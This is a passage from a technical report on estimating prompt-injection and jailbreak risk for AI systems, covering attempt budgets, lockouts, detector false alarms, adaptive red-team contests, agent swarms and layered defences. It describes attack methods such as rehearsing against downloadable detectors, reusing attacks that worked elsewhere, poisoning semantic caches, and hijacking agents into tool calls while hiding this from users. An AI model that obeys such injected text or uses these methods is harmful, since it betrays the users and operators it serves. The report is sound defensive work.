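
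1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *m*

With 100 pairs and an *m* of 5 percent, the risk is 5.95 percent. Increasing the list to a million pairs would reduce it only to just over 5 percent. Wang and colleagues' other example, with 1,000 pairs and an *m* of 1 percent, gives a risk of 1.1 percent. In both examples, most of the risk comes from the model's own failures. Unlike an encryption key, which an attacker has to guess correctly, the markers can fail without being guessed, because a language model can obey an instruction that is still inside them.

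Measurements by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. They ran 1,200 attack texts five times each against four models of that period, and the attacks succeeded 1.83 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.92 percent on GPT-4, 4.28 percent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17 percent on Llama 3.3. Success on Llama varied widely by type of attack, and attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33.4 percent of the time. An attacker who noticed this would use only role-play. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with one list of markers and five wordings of the developer's instructions, attacks succeeded between 21 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the wording. The attack texts were fixed, and they left adaptive attacks to future work.

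Random markers add only 0.06 milliseconds per request and make the closing marker harder to forge. But an engineer cannot calculate *p* from the number of possible markers the way a bank can from the number of possible PINs.

### Estimating how many attempts an attacker gets

For an AI system, the operator usually has to estimate *k* as well. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and wants to jailbreak a commercial chatbot that charges one cent per message. That buys 100,000 messages. If an account accepts one message every ten seconds, it can send about 60,000 in a week. If the operator closes each account after ten blocked messages, an attacker with 20 accounts can fail only 200 times. The lowest of these limits determines *k*, so slowing messages down or raising their price would change little here, while another 20 accounts would double the number of attempts.

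Testers need the same figures. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, recommends sending each hostile text several times and notes that a thorough test takes longer if the target permits fewer connections. Testers who stay within one account's limit will therefore underestimate an attacker who has twenty accounts.

Attackers gain more from each attempt when they get feedback on it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless and combine the answers elsewhere. The attacker learned only whether the service had allowed or blocked each request. Using that feedback, a standard learning algorithm found ways of presenting the requests that succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for an attacker who kept to one fixed approach.

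An operator can give the same vague reply to every refused request, but a jailbreaker can still see whether the forbidden answer arrived. However, Selvi warns that a model may invent a result, such as a list of its hidden instructions, and so lead the attacker to believe that a failed attempt worked.

All these limits apply only to attempts that reach the operator. The limit of 100 failures doesn't affect a thief who has stolen the password file and tests guesses on another computer. According to NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers*, from an earlier edition of the login standard, a password that is adequate when the login system limits guesses would have to be considerably longer to withstand this kind of offline attack.

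An attacker can rehearse against an AI system in the same way, by buying the product or downloading one of its parts. Meta, for example, publishes its injection detector, Prompt Guard. According to Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard takes 100 to 500 milliseconds to check a text. One computer could test 172,800 to 864,000 texts a day, and none of the failures would appear in the logs of a company that uses the detector. The operator should assume that *k* is very large for any control the attacker can copy, even if the live system allows only three failures.

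### Attacks that others have already tried

An attacker can also start with a text that has worked for someone else. Willison saw people doing this on Twitter in 2022, and a later study measured how often it happened in a game called Tensor Trust. Players protected a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into other players' accounts by submitting text. Each player could read every attack on their own account and see whether it succeeded.

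Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*What Victims Take Away*, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. They compared each attack a player received with similar attacks circulating at the same time that never reached that player. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent for the matched attacks. Most copying happened on the first day. Players rarely reused attacks that had nearly worked.

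Texts that the attacker had first received from another player made up 8.9 percent of the attacks in the analysis but 23.2 percent of the successful ones. They succeeded 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for texts that the attacker was the first to use. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have an 83 percent chance of causing a breach at the higher rate and a 34 percent chance at the lower rate. Some of this difference may come from the players, since most of those who reused attacks already attacked a lot. The game also rewarded attacking and ran on models that are now old, so the percentages are unlikely to apply directly to crime.

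The same records helped players repair their defences. After a player changed a defence, the success rate of attacks similar to the one that had beaten it fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to their success rate against other players. But repairs were often incomplete. Attacks with identical text succeeded 86 percent of the time before the change and still succeeded 36 percent of the time afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe the technique to the target without showing the full text of the attack, though they have not tested whether this would reduce copying.

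This means the first attempt in an operator's logs may follow earlier attempts that somebody else made against another company's product.

### The race between success and detection

A fixed limit such as three PIN attempts is rare in AI systems. More often, each failed attempt carries some risk that the operator will notice and shut the attacker out. Let *d* be the probability of this after a failure. An attempt then has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability *p*, it fails and ends the attack with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where they started. If *W* is the attacker's chance of eventually winning, then

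*W* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*W*

and solving for *W* gives

*W* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With a *p* of 1 percent and a *d* of 10 percent, the attacker wins about 9 percent of the time. When both numbers are small, *W* depends almost entirely on their ratio, so doubling the chance of detection lowers *W* about as much as halving the failure rate.

An attacker who can return under a new name can run the race again. With ten identities, the chance of at least one win is 1 − (1 − 0.092)¹⁰, or 62 percent. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning when *p* is 1 percent and the operator cannot connect the identities.

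| Chance of a shutout after each failure | 1 identity | 10 identities | 100 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 percent | 9% | 62% | over 99% |
| 50 percent | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 100 percent | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Even if an operator closes every account after its first failed attempt, an attacker with 100 accounts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Each account still allows one attempt, so the attacker gets 100 independent attempts.

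The calculation also assumes that the defender shuts the attacker out before the next attempt. If an analyst needs an hour to respond and the attacker sends ten messages a minute, the attacker gets another 600 attempts, and at a *p* of 1 percent at least one will almost certainly succeed. Shacham and colleagues criticized alerting an administrator for the same reason. Automatic lockouts avoid the delay but act on alarms that nobody has checked.

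### Why lockouts need identities that are costly to replace

The attacker described earlier has $1,000, pays one cent per message, and loses each account after ten failures. If *p* is 0.1 percent and a new account costs ten cents, each account costs 20 cents including its ten messages. The attacker can afford 5,000 accounts and 50,000 attempts, and is practically certain to succeed. If a new account costs $50, the attacker can afford only 19 accounts and 190 attempts, and the chance of success falls to 17 percent. If *p* were 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in those 190 attempts would still be 85 percent, so expensive accounts give good protection only if the control is already fairly strong.

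A service can limit new accounts without charging a fee. It can require a payment card, a verified company or a waiting period before it grants full access. It can also trust accounts with a long history more than new ones. All of these measures also burden honest newcomers, and some reduce privacy.

Sun and colleagues examined how well an operator can stop attacks without such a cost. They considered an ideal defender who knows the full history of requests and every link between accounts that the service can observe. If honest users keep returning under recognizable accounts, and the attacker uses new ones with a fixed plan and no retries, the defender can treat new accounts as suspicious and stop the attack with few wrongful blocks. If honest users also arrive under new accounts, the defender can no longer use newness to tell them from the attacker. If the attacker can retry and learn from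 each block, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty at any fixed low rate of wrongful blocks.

Their result depends on honest users and attackers sending requests that look the same, so it does not apply directly to an attack that is recognizable on its own. For other attacks, they conclude that a defence needs something more, such as reliable links between identities, a way to make new identities harder to create, or control over how people use the answers.

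Lockouts can also harm the people they protect, because anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the system locks the owner out. NIST says it chose the limit of 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery. It also permits further measures to keep attackers from locking out the real user.

Prompt injection makes attempts harder to limit. When an assistant reads a hostile email, the account it is using belongs to the victim, so closing that account would punish the wrong person. The operator has to act against the sender, who may be able to get a new email address for free.

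### How false alarms limit detection

*d* is high only if an operator acts on alarms, and most alarms may be false. Suppose 1 document in 100,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 99 percent of hostile documents and 1 percent of harmless ones. Among ten million documents, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless documents. Only 99 of about 100,100 alarms are correct, or roughly 1 in 1,000.

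At two minutes per alarm, one person would need about two years of full-time work to check them all, and would probably stop reading carefully after several hundred false alarms in a row. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless documents, a false-alarm rate a thousand times lower.

Real detectors have had similar error rates. Wang and colleagues cite PromptShield, which catches 94.5 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They also cite methods that flag improbable text and have a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. With 1 hostile document in 100,000, at most 1 in 10,000 alarms from such a method would be correct. The share of hostile documents matters as much as the detector. If it were 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 11 alarms from the 99 percent detector would be correct. An operator therefore has to measure this share in their own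 traffic, and it may differ greatly between public webpages and internal memos.

The detector may still be useful for blocking. If it silently withholds each flagged document from the agent, it blocks 99 percent of the hostile documents and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Losing those harmless documents is acceptable for some products. But an operator cannot call an investigator or close an account every time the detector flags a document.

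The repeated-attempt formula also applies to honest users. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one. A service that closed accounts after the first alarm would soon lose most of its customers.

A better rule is to close an account only after several alarms. If the limit is five, only about 0.3 percent of honest users would lose their accounts within 100 messages. If each of an attacker's attempts has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and every failed attempt raises an alarm, the attacker would have a 4.9 percent chance of succeeding before the fifth alarm, compared with 1 percent if the service closed the account after the first.

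False alarms are not independent, because some people write about security for a living and will set off the detector repeatedly. Counting alarms per account also does not stop someone who opens a new account after every fourth alarm.

### When the attacker cannot try again

Much of this reasoning assumes that the attacker can see a failure and respond to it. Someone who hides an instruction in a document often cannot, because the document goes to a company, an agent reads it at some unknown time, and the attacker hears nothing. On this view, a 99 percent control does leave a risk of about 1 percent.

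The objection holds in some cases. A dishonest supplier might send a company an invoice containing a hidden instruction for its agent to approve the payment. If the attempt fails, the supplier has no good excuse to send a second invoice, so *k* is close to 1. The supplier also has little chance to prepare, because the agent is private and unlike any product on the market. The company can reasonably give more weight to *p* than the operator of a public chatbot would.

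If the attack steals information, however, the attacker usually learns whether it worked. In the email example, the attacker receives the passport number if the attack succeeds. If nothing arrives within a few days, the attacker can assume that the email failed and send a different one.

Rehearsal removes much of the remaining protection. An attacker who subscribes to the same email assistant can send hostile messages to their own account hundreds of times and keep the text that works most often. If that text works 60 percent of the time in rehearsal, a single attempt on the victim's assistant may have close to a 60 percent chance of success, even if the filter misses only 1 percent of hostile texts on average. The chance may be lower than in rehearsal because the victim's other emails, settings and model version may differ. An attacker who copies a text that has worked for somebody else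 gets a similar advantage without testing.

An attacker can also avoid retries by reaching many targets at once, as with a hostile webpage that a million agents read. *LaCache*, a 2026 paper, describes such an attack on the semantic caches that some services use to save computing time. A semantic cache stores answers and returns a stored one when a new question has nearly the same meaning. An attacker can submit a query that the cache treats as equivalent to a common question but that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. People who later ask the common question then receive that answer.

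Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LaCache* that 79 to 95 percent of such planted answers reached the intended question when the cache had no defence. Their defence, which also compares the opening words of the stored answer with those of a newly generated one, reduced the figure to between 0 and 4 percent in the main tests. When the attacker knew about the defence and optimized against it, 4 of 200 queries got past both checks in one type of attack and none did in the other.

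A 2 percent failure rate could still be too high here. Liang and colleagues report that an attacker needs on the order of a hundred candidate queries for a 50 percent chance of getting past the defence. Someone with copies of the models can prepare and test these queries in private. This preparation carries over only partly to a different system, since queries optimized for one text-matching model worked against others 23 to 65 percent of the time. But the attacker needs only one query to work, and the service will then give the planted answer to everyone who asks the question until somebody removes it from the cache.

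## Measuring the failure rate against an attacker who adapts

Every calculation so far has started from a value of *p*. The easiest way to measure *p* is to run a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks written without reference to the control under test, and count how many get through. Anyone can repeat this test, and a buyer can use it to compare two products. But the people who wrote the list were aiming at other targets, often older ones, and a real attacker will rewrite any attack the control blocks.

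*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that writers on the subject call "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the control works and designs the attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the target repeatedly and revises the attack after each result. An attacker can have one ability without the other, for example by studying a filter but getting only one attempt, or by making a thousand attempts without knowing what is blocking them. A claim that a control "withstood adaptive attacks" could refer to either kind of attacker.

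### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

Their automated attacks work in a loop. A language model proposes attack texts, each text is scored on the target's response, and the scores guide the next round. One version keeps the highest-scoring texts and has the model vary them. Another uses reinforcement learning, which retrains the attacking model to produce more texts like those that scored well. For some defences the researchers also used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and they ran an online contest in which more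 than 500 people attacked by hand. For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell the user's request from outside data, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside data. AgentDojo is a public set of simulated office tasks with hostile text planted in the data. Its static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the same static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and the adaptive search 96 percent.

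Detectors did little better. The search got past Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90 percent of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, still let through 71 percent of attacks. The attacker saw each detector's confidence score and could use it to judge whether a rewording was closer to getting through. A live product doesn't have to reveal that score, but an attacker who downloads the detector can read it on their own machine.

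MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. Keeping this design secret gave some protection, but not much. An attacker who knew the design succeeded 95 percent of the time, while one who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76 percent of the time by finding texts that happened to work only in the first run.

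Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. An operator can't infer from a 95 percent success rate under those conditions what an attacker could do with 50 messages. They also followed each defence's original test setup, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Still, a static result of 1 or 2 percent did not predict the adaptive result.

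### How to run an adaptive test

A tester should set the attacker's goal, knowledge, feedback and budget before the first attempt. Changing any of them can change the result, so a failure rate published without them is hard to interpret.

The goal should be something a program can check. For the email assistant, the goal might be to get a message containing the passport number sent to an address the tester controls. Nasr and colleagues warn that when a language model judges the results, an attack may fool the judge instead of the target, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

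The safe assumption about knowledge is that the attacker knows the control's design but not its passwords or keys. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. Feedback is what the attacker learns after each attempt, which can range from nothing to the target's full reasoning. The budget is the number of attempts per scenario, and it should match the *k* that the operator expects a real attacker to have, including any private rehearsal.

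The attack then has to adapt within that budget, because a hundred prepared texts are a weaker test than a hundred attempts by someone who reads each result. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at OpenAI, using the same attacking model and number of queries. In one condition the attacker made independent attempts, and in the other it made them in sequence and saw each result. The sequential attacker broke more of the test cases, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

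For each scenario, the tester records which attempt first succeeded, or that none did. These records can be used to calculate the share of scenarios breached within 1, 10 or 100 attempts, as in Anthropic's curves for its Claude models. The tester should also run ordinary tasks with the control switched on, because a control that blocks everything would get a perfect security score. In one test by He and colleagues, an agent behind PromptGuard resisted attacks slightly better than their own retrained agent, but it completed the user's task only 16 percent of the time, while the retrained agent did so 58 percent of the time.

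Finally, the tester repeats the exercise with a stronger attacker. If the attacker's success rate rises, the earlier rate was low partly because the first attacker was weak.

### Contests with human attackers

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built around an email assistant much like the one in this report's running example. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise some emails or answer a question about them, and one of the emails came from the contestant. To win, the contestant needed that email to reach the model, get past a detector and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Contestants knew in general how the defences worked, learned which of these steps each submission had passed, and faced no penalty for failing. They could not see the assistant's answers or its system prompt.

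Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. Fewer than 1 percent of submissions in the first phase succeeded. Teams that succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker, which looks for changes in the model's internal activity after it reads outside data, and 506 against a second language model that judged whether an email was an attack.

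The typical successful team probably needed far fewer than the average of 89 submissions to beat the text classifier, because a few teams must have needed a great many. The standard deviation was 426, nearly five times the average. It would have been about as large as the average if every team had the same constant chance of success on every submission. An operator who limited each account to 80 attempts because that is below the average would still give many attackers enough attempts to succeed.

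The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded. In one setting, the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and contestants also had to extract a figure from another email. There, 60 percent of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier succeeded, compared with 44 percent for TaskTracker and 32 percent for the judging model. The figure of 506 therefore understates how hard the judging model was to beat. A fairer report would give the share of all teams that had succeeded after 10, 100 and 1,000 submissions.

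Hiding an attack made it less effective. About 19 percent of the emails that the detectors caught in the first phase made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4 percent of those that went undetected. A tester who measures only how many attacks get past a detector will therefore overestimate the number of breaches.

The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran the second phase. The updated text classifier caught 68 percent of the first-phase emails that had triggered the email tool, but only 49 percent of such emails from the second phase, when contestants were attacking the new defences. The newer versions of TaskTracker caught a larger share in the second phase than in the first. The second phase changed many things, so nobody can say how much of either shift came from attackers adapting.

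Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the contest's attacks on models that had not taken part. Attacks from earlier agent benchmarks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2 percent of the time, but 22.8 percent of the contest's attacks worked. Both figures come from static attack sets, so the choice of set alone changed the result more than a hundredfold. The contest covered only one kind of goal, sending an email, and its original target models were small and are now old.

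*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a broader contest run by Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them, or 3.2 percent, succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and also gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, failing on 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts, but participants eventually breached it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 8.5 percent of attempts, and at least once in all 37 scenarios.

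For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. If the models had only a few weaknesses, participants should have succeeded less often as they used those up, although they could also succeed repeatedly with variants of one method.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore get a perfect score on a static set of attacks collected from weak models even though other attacks would beat it.

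Participants in this contest had more information than most real attackers, since they saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. They also varied in skill and moved between models and scenarios, so the 0.5 percent covers the whole group's attempts and cannot be used to calculate the chance that one determined person succeeds within 100 tries.

### One turn or several

Each attack in the Gray Swan contest had a single turn, which ended once the agent had read the hostile text and acted. Real attackers can often continue, in one of two ways. In a multi-turn conversation, the target remembers the earlier messages, so the attacker can lead it gradually towards the forbidden request. In a multi-round attack, the target treats each message as new, and only the attacker remembers the earlier attempts. Sending the email assistant a different hostile email every day is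 a multi-round attack.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a test with 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks, reads the response and changes its approach. The attacker succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time when they scored only its first turn. A single-turn test stops there, before the attacker has learned anything about the target.

Multi-turn conversations need their own tests because earlier turns change what the model is responding to. The steep rise in jailbreak success that Promptfoo reported for GPT-5.2 involved such conversations. A good single-turn result is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will resist jailbreaks over an hour-long conversation, though it is better evidence for an agent that reads one document, acts and retains nothing afterward.

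### An agent swarm against Gemini 4 Argon

By autumn 2026, attacks written by people were becoming less effective against the strongest models. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest worked on recent Gemini models. In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026).

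The test consists of 100 scenarios in which a model has tools from two unrelated areas. In one, a user asks the model to book a tutoring session, and the model also has a tool for recording health data. The attacker controls part of the text that the booking tool returns and tries to make the model call the health tool next with a specified blood pressure and heart rate. A program counts the attack as a success only if the model calls the right tool and all the inputs match the specified ones almost exactly.

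The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each team starts with a suggested strategy from a collection the researchers built by attacking an older Gemini model. An agent writes a hostile text, tries it on the target, reads the response and the score, and revises. Agents can post notes for their team, read summaries of other teams' notes and look up the best texts found so far. Each agent has 20 tries, so the swarm can query the target at most 320 times per scenario. It stops at the first success.

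The table shows attack resistance as a percentage of the 100 scenarios. The targets used extended reasoning, which the attackers could not see.

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Argon attacks, 150 queries | Argon attacks, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
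| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when the smaller Gemini models attacked it with 150 queries, and a tester who stopped there could have reported a perfect result. When Argon attacked itself, resistance fell to 87 percent within 150 queries and to 66 percent at the full budget. Only the attacker's ability and budget changed between these tests.

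Even Argon's perfect score depended on which model attacked it. In a separate comparison, Kurakin and colleagues also let models from other companies attack Argon, again with 150 queries. Its resistance was 96.7 percent against Kimi K3 and 96.9 percent against GLM-5.3. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had found no successful attacks in the main test, it was 99.1 percent.

The rise in breaches between 150 and 320 queries fits an attacker that learns. The swarm breached 13 of the 100 scenarios with its first 150 queries. At the same rate, the next 170 queries would have breached about 13 more, but they breached 21. Anthropic's curves mostly show the opposite pattern, with the success rate falling as attempts increase. With only 100 scenarios, some of the difference may be luck, and against Gemini 3.8 Flash the final result is almost exactly what a constant rate predicts.

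Argon's resistance within 150 queries fell from 100 to 92 percent when the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read Argon's reasoning during the attack. An operator who shows users a model's full reasoning may therefore be helping attackers improve their attacks.

The largest effect came from letting the attackers carry lessons from one scenario to the next. In the main test, their collection of strategies stayed fixed. In another run, they started with an empty collection and added each method that worked. With Argon attacking, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance within 150 queries fell from 34 percent with the fixed collection to 5 percent with the growing one. Kurakin and colleagues did not report this condition for Argon as a target, so 66 percent may not be its worst case.

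These figures may also overstate the danger. The researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that normally surround Gemini models. The attackers' goals were harmless tool calls, which Kurakin and colleagues chose in order to test whether a model follows the right person's instructions, separately from whether it recognises a harmful action. They argue that harmless steps can add up to harm, since listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks that together make a ransomware attack. But a model that can be tricked into recording a heart rate might still refuse to send away a passport number.

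In a smaller test, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with Gemini's outside defences switched on. It succeeded in 6 of them, or 7.5 percent, within 25 queries per scenario. Without those defences, the same attacker had beaten the same model in about 89 percent of the new scenarios, though with six times as many queries. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap came from the defences.

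Kurakin and colleagues think that models that are good at prompt injection also tend to be good at other kinds of hacking. Argon, by far the strongest of the five attacking models in their test, was also by far the strongest on a separate benchmark for exploiting software flaws. Five models is a small sample, and the rankings of the other four match less well across the two tests. But if the link holds, a measured failure rate will go out of date whenever attackers get access to a more capable model. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that hardening the model should not be the only defence, which is also the argument for designs that enforce limits outside the model.

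### When the developer trains the attacker

OpenAI has gone further and trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack. According to Wallace and colleagues, it learned by playing against several other models at once. It earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their original tasks. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses pushed it to examine each one and find what worked against it.

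GPT-Red could also prepare an attack in private and then use it on a live system. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, and Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a simulation of it to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order another product worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel a customer's order.

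OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from Gray Swan's contest against the new model and, after correcting one grading mistake, found that none worked. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and could query the model while writing them, it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. Because that figure is an average over attempts, the share of scenarios breached at least once could be higher. The test also left out the system's other safeguards, which would tend to lower real success rates.

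GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6, so a test by a different attacker is more informative. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, which reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, and 20.8 percent of the time against the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own tests showed clear progress from each model to the next, but this benchmark showed almost none. The result suggests that training against one attacker may carry over poorly to attacks from elsewhere, though it is not conclusive, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and the benchmark uses ready-made attacks.

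He and colleagues found a possible reason in November 2026. They compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the practice tasks, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

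The copy trained on the larger collection was weaker. The strongest of the three new attacks succeeded 47.5 percent of the time against it and 27.5 percent against the other copy. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more rewards by rewording that trick than by looking for another. Both attackers had a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measured differences in wording, which a model can produce without changing its method.

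The gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40, so chance could explain some of it. The researchers had also picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. *AutoPI* (2026) also cites a similar case, in which adding attacks based on just two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

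The attacker developed by He et al. earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a method it has not found before. After the small models trained on its attacks, standard static attacks succeeded against them less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers that kept revising their attacks over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 difficult tasks.

A company that says it tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks tells a buyer little unless it also says how many different methods those attacks used. Even that number is hard to compare between companies. *AutoPI* points out that researchers measure variety with their own lists of methods, and nobody has checked He and colleagues' automatic grading of variety against human judgement.

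### What a test with no failures proves

Some tests end without a single successful attack, and it is tempting to conclude that *p* is zero. Suppose a control passes *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

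Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent. A hundred tests without a failure give a bound of 3 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

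Anthropic reported no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes one safeguard that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions before they run. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/129, or 2.3 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still have about a 27 percent chance of recording no successful attacks. At 2.3 percent, an attacker who tried 30 independent scenarios would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

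The 2.3 percent upper bound applies to the share of scenarios breached within 10 attempts.抱Counting the 10 attempts at each scenario separately, 1,290 in total, would reduce the upper bound to 3/1,290, or 0.23 percent, but that figure is less safe because the attempts are not independent. Attempts in the same scenario share a task, a webpage and a goal, and without safeguards, Opus 5's failures clustered heavily in a few scenarios.

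Even this bound is valid only if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the product. They can't be, because nobody has a list of those situations to draw from. Testers choose scenarios that they can think of and build, and several may be variations on one idea. If the 129 scenarios behaved like 20 independent ones, the bound would be about 14 percent. Testers also often make things easy for the attacker in order to find weaknesses, which can make a product look worse than it is. A real attacker, however, will look for the kind of webpage or task that the testers left out.

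The rule's upper bound also applies only to the attackers in the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Argon in 100 scenarios and breached none, which gave an upper bound of 3 percent. Argon then attacked the same scenarios with the same number of queries and breached 13 percent of them.

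## Combining several imperfect controls

An operator whose control lets 1 attack in 100 through can add a second control behind it. Suppose the email assistant has a filter that screens incoming messages for hidden instructions, and a checker that examines each message the assistant is about to send. Each misses 1 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, an attack gets past both with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. An attacker then needs 6,932 attempts for a 50 percent chance of a breach, compared with 69 against the filter alone.

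There is a good case for combining controls, which security engineers call defence in depth. Building another mediocre classifier is usually far easier than making one classifier a hundred times better. One layer can also catch attacks that another misses. For example, the checker may stop a passport number from leaving even if the hostile instruction arrived in a calendar invitation that the filter never screened. But multiplying their failure rates gives the right answer only if the checker also stops 99 percent of the attacks that got past the filter, which are not a random sample of all attacks.

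### When two controls miss the same attacks

A checker that stops 99 percent of attacks when tested by itself may still miss half of those that get past the filter. The pair then misses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent, of attacks. The attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of success, so the checker has only doubled the number of attempts needed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact miss rate for two layers that examine the same input:

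*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same attacks. In the example where the checker misses half, *ρ* is about 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 0.11 percent, eleven times the rate for independent layers.

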